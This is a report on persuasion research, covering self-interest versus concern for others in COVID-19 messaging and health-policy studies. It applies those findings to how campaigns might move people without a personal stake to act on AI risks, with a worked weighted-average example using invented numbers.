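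Jason Weeden and Robert Kurzban, whose book *The Hidden Agenda of the Political Mind* argues that self-interest shapes political opinions, reject the consensus in ProSocial World's *We like to think people vote against their self interest*. Their view deserves serious attention because people's interests may influence which party they join. If a low-paid worker supports a party because it promises higher benefits, an analysis that attributes her opinion on benefits to party loyalty will miss the influence of her pay.

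Self-interest can also slow a change of opinion. Between 2008 and 2010, Republicans became more opposed to universal health insurance, but strong Republicans who worried about their own medical bills were less likely to switch to opposing it.

There is still a strong case that self-interest is only weakly linked to opinions, but this doesn't contradict the drinking-age study, which concerned action. *Hands Off My Obamacare* (Reny and Sears, 2020) examined both opinions and action after the 2010 US health reform, which required people without insurance to buy it or pay a fine. Symbolic attitudes greatly outweighed self-interest in people's opinions of health policy, but in data from more than a million people, both were associated with the decision to buy insurance. A Republican who disliked the law could criticize it to a pollster without risking anything, but going without insurance might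 leave him with a hospital bill.

Unlike giving an opinion, buying insurance costs money and benefits the buyer. Either difference could explain why self-interest mattered more for buying insurance. The drinking-age study suggests that cost or effort matters even when the benefit is shared, since one student's phone calls would hardly have changed the result. Crano's reanalysis of the busing data also fits, because having a stake had little effect on people's opinions but strengthened the link between opinions and political behaviour. None of these studies randomly assigned who had a stake, so the conclusion is tentative.

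For AI, this suggests that a retiree may support rules to protect workers about as readily as a worker does, but be less willing to give up an evening for them. A poll showing that 70% of the public favours a rule would then be a poor guide to how many would attend a meeting. Campaigners could ask people without a stake for something quick, such as a signature, although in the experiment by Battiston and colleagues, few people signed even after saying they would.

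### Protecting yourself or protecting others

During the COVID-19 pandemic, researchers could compare appeals to self-interest with appeals to concern for others, because staying at home protected both the person who did it and other people. Jordan, Yoeli and Rand (2021) wrote three versions of a message for *Don't get it or don't spread it*. The personal version called the virus "a serious threat to you" and urged people to keep themselves safe. The public version made the same points about the reader's community, and the third combined the two.

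The researchers repeated the comparison as the pandemic went on. The March figures are average intentions to take precautions, on a scale from 0 to 100, and the April figures are the increases after people read the message.

| When, in 2020 | Outcome | Personal | Public | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14–16 March (1,930 people) | Intention | 79.9 | 82.5 | 81.1 |
| 17–30 April (3,985 people) | Increase in intention | +3.6 | +3.3 | +3.0 |
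| 21–23 December (61,312 people) | Clicked a link to a contact-tracing app | 6.27% | 6.64% | 7.33% |

In March, the public message outperformed the personal one by about 2.6 points (d = 0.16), a small but fairly secure difference. By April, the difference had disappeared (0.1 points after adjustment, with a margin of error of about 0.6).

The United States had fewer than 2,000 confirmed cases during the first experiments and at least 500,000 by the second set. Perhaps readers in March thought their own risk was too low for the personal message to matter much, and this changed as the virus spread. If so, an appeal to protect others would be a good choice for AI risks that still seem remote. But Jordan and colleagues couldn't identify the reason, and neither message changed how threatening people thought the virus was. The April participants had also answered the same questions just before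 reading, so some may have repeated their answers.

The December test measured an action, but its design was weak. A COVID-19 website put the three messages in its newsletter on three different days and assigned readers to them by surname. The combined message did best, but it ran on a different day from the others, under a different subject line and above different news. Clicks also don't show whether anyone installed the app.

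Other experiments make it hard to name a general winner:

- On Facebook, Banker and Park's *Evaluating prosocial COVID-19 messaging frames* (2020) found that "protect your community" drew fewer clicks than "protect yourself", while "protect your loved ones" did as well.
- In Denmark, text messages about the threat to the reader or their family strengthened intentions to stay at home, but messages about other people or the country did not. None clearly increased the number who later said that they had stayed at home.
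- In Japan, one experiment found that personal and public messages raised intentions equally.
- In hospitals, before the pandemic, messages about patients' safety improved staff's hand hygiene more than messages about their own safety.

Jordan and colleagues, who review most of this work, reasonably conclude that evidence is limited that appeals to help others do worse than appeals to self-interest. But the Facebook and Danish results suggest that appeals to help others should focus on people the reader knows.

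Concern for others also predicted intentions to take precautions within the surveys. In a sample of 748 people matched to the US population, those who saw a major threat to the public intended to take more precautions, and this link was stronger than the link with personal vulnerability (0.37 against 0.19 in a model that included both). Jordan and colleagues also traced 1,522 participants who had played a game years earlier in which they could share money with a stranger. Those who had given more intended to take more precautions, but generosity accounted for less than 1% of the variation in intentions.

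None of this evidence comes from people without a stake, because every participant could have caught the virus. The closest comparison is between healthier people, who had less to fear, and others. In Jordan and colleagues' first experiment, the public message seemed to work especially well for people who rated their health as good. The evidence for this was weaker in their second experiment, so they decided not to rely on the finding.

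### Other people's children and other people's jobs

The best evidence on AI is the message ranking in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*. People without children still ranked messages about children second, and people over 65 responded strongly to messages about both jobs and children. The older respondents may have been thinking of their own families, since those with adult children responded most strongly. The ranking doesn't show whether either group would act.

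Trippenbach and colleagues describe a group they call World Guardians, estimated at 31.2 million people across the five countries surveyed. They tend to be older and better off, and they feel AI threatens their own jobs less than other people's. Yet they are almost twice as likely as average to worry that AI will make life harder for future generations. Sixty percent think there is too little regulation, and the group often signs petitions.

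Another, smaller group, the Tech-Positive Urbanites, has about 20.2 million members, who worry mainly about their own jobs and finances and are also politically active. The researchers chose both groups from 20 partly because their members were active, so comparing them can't show whether a personal stake makes people act. Still, a campaign can find many politically active people who worry about AI mainly on behalf of others.

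### Working out the effect on a new audience

A message that works on people with a stake may do less for an audience that contains few of them. If researchers know how each group responds, they can estimate the overall effect with a weighted average:

effect in a new audience = sum over groups of (group's share of the audience × effect in that group)

Suppose a charity writes a message about children's chatbots, with a link for emailing a representative. To test the message, the charity takes 2,000 people from school mailing lists and sends it to half of them. The numbers are invented.

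| Group | Increase in the share who send an email | Share of the trial | Share of the town |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parents of schoolchildren | 5 points | 80% | 20% |
| Everyone else | 1 point | 20% | 80% |

Trial: 0.80 × 5 + 0.20 × 1 = 4.2 points

Town: 0.20 × 5 + 0.80 × 1 = 1.8 points

The message would have less than half the effect in the town, even though parents and non-parents would each respond as they did in the trial. The estimate for the town is also much less certain. If 4% of people would have sent an email anyway, the trial result has a margin of error of about 2 points, so the message clearly worked there. The margin for the town is more than 3 points, because the 400 people in the trial who weren't parents get four-fifths of the weight in that estimate, so the charity couldn't rule out that the message would have no effect in the town.

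The formula also assumes that people in each group respond the same way everywhere. Non-parents on a school mailing list may be teachers or grandparents, who care more about children's chatbots than other non-parents do. In that case even 1.8 points would be too high.

The formula can't estimate the effect on a group that a trial left out. US postal inspectors' letters reduced responses to scams by five percentage points among people who had already fallen for one. If such people made up 2% of the public and the letters did nothing for anyone else, sending them to everybody would reduce responses by 0.02 × 5 = 0.1 percentage points. But the trial included only past victims, and the letters could raise or lower responses among everyone else.

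The groups can be defined by news preference rather than stake. In the study of big-city news in rural America, differences in precautions appeared only among people who preferred local news. A campaign through local television would therefore do little in an audience that rarely watches it, even if its members had a lot to lose.

### How advice about AI differs from advice in the pandemic

An effect measured in 2020 might not recur for AI precautions, even with the right mix of people, because following advice about COVID-19 was a different kind of task.

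| Feature | Keeping one's distance in 2020 | Agreeing a family code word | Writing in support of an AI safety rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counts of the harm | Frequent, often for each county | Yearly complaints to the FBI, far from complete | None for a catastrophe that hasn't happened |
| Legal backing | Stay-at-home orders in much of the United States | None | None |
| Does it work? | Fewer contacts meant fewer chances to catch or pass on the virus | Yes, if people remember to ask for it | Only if officials respond, and the rule works |
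| Can others see it? | Usually | No | Only if the writer tells them |
| Whom does it protect? | The person and everyone they meet | The household | Everyone |

Most of these differences should make advice about AI less effective. A reader in 2020 could watch local COVID-19 cases rise and fall, which showed the danger and gave some sign that precautions were working. Someone who writes to a senator about AI gets no such feedback.

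Legal backing seems less important, since newspaper coverage had a small effect in Sweden even without a lockdown. But Swedes were following a public health agency's advice, whereas advice to press for AI rules usually comes from campaigners, and other campaigners may be asking for the opposite.

Visibility may matter more for people with no personal stake, since approval is one of the few things they can gain. MIT Sloan's *Mask Appeal*, which summarises a checklist by Yoeli and Rand, recommends stressing the benefit to the community so that people want others to see them as good citizens and expect some social pressure to comply. Masks suit that approach because everyone can see who is wearing one. A family's code word has to stay secret, but a school could invite families to put up a sticker saying that they have agreed on one. A petition could display its signatories' names with their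 permission. Nobody seems to have tested either idea for AI.

The pandemic advice also let people protect themselves and others with the same action, so one message could appeal to both motives. With AI, protecting yourself and protecting others usually take different actions. A woman with no close family gains little from a code word, and having one doesn't protect her neighbours. She could help an elderly neighbour set one up with his son, or support a rule on voice-cloning companies.

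### Which findings are likely to carry over?

Explicit advice is the most likely to work on people with no personal stake. They need to know whom to write to and what to ask for as much as anyone else does, and a link or a deadline removes the same obstacles for them. But in the Yale tetanus experiment, nobody who received only instructions got the injection. An audience with no stake would need a reason to act that concerns other people, and then a specific request, such as "Ring your neighbour tonight and tell her to hang up on anyone who demands money."

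Framing will probably change the opinions of people without a stake about as much as anyone else's. Battiston and colleagues' pessimistic statement increased demand for political action without making people fear more for their own jobs, but it did not make them more willing to sign a petition. Research on self-interest gives no reason to expect a stronger effect on action among people with less to lose. A campaign could therefore rely on framing to improve poll results but not to recruit volunteers.

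Appeals to personal relevance have to be adapted for this audience, because it would be false to tell a retiree that AI threatens his job. A message could truthfully say that his granddaughter will soon be looking for her first job, and the Facebook result for "loved ones" suggests that this might work as well as a direct appeal. People with no such relative may be influenced more by who is speaking. The Missouri students gave more weight to the source when the proposed exam wouldn't affect them, so a trusted messenger might change this audience's opinions more than another argument would.

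The effect of locality is the least likely to transfer to AI, because most harm from AI doesn't spread from town to town as a virus does. Rural Americans responded to an outbreak in a distant city, but they may have feared that the virus would reach them, so this isn't good evidence of concern for strangers. A local story could have more effect where the harm is local. If a town's largest employer replaced its call-centre staff with AI, a retiree there might see the shops close and his neighbours move away, even though he had no job to lose.
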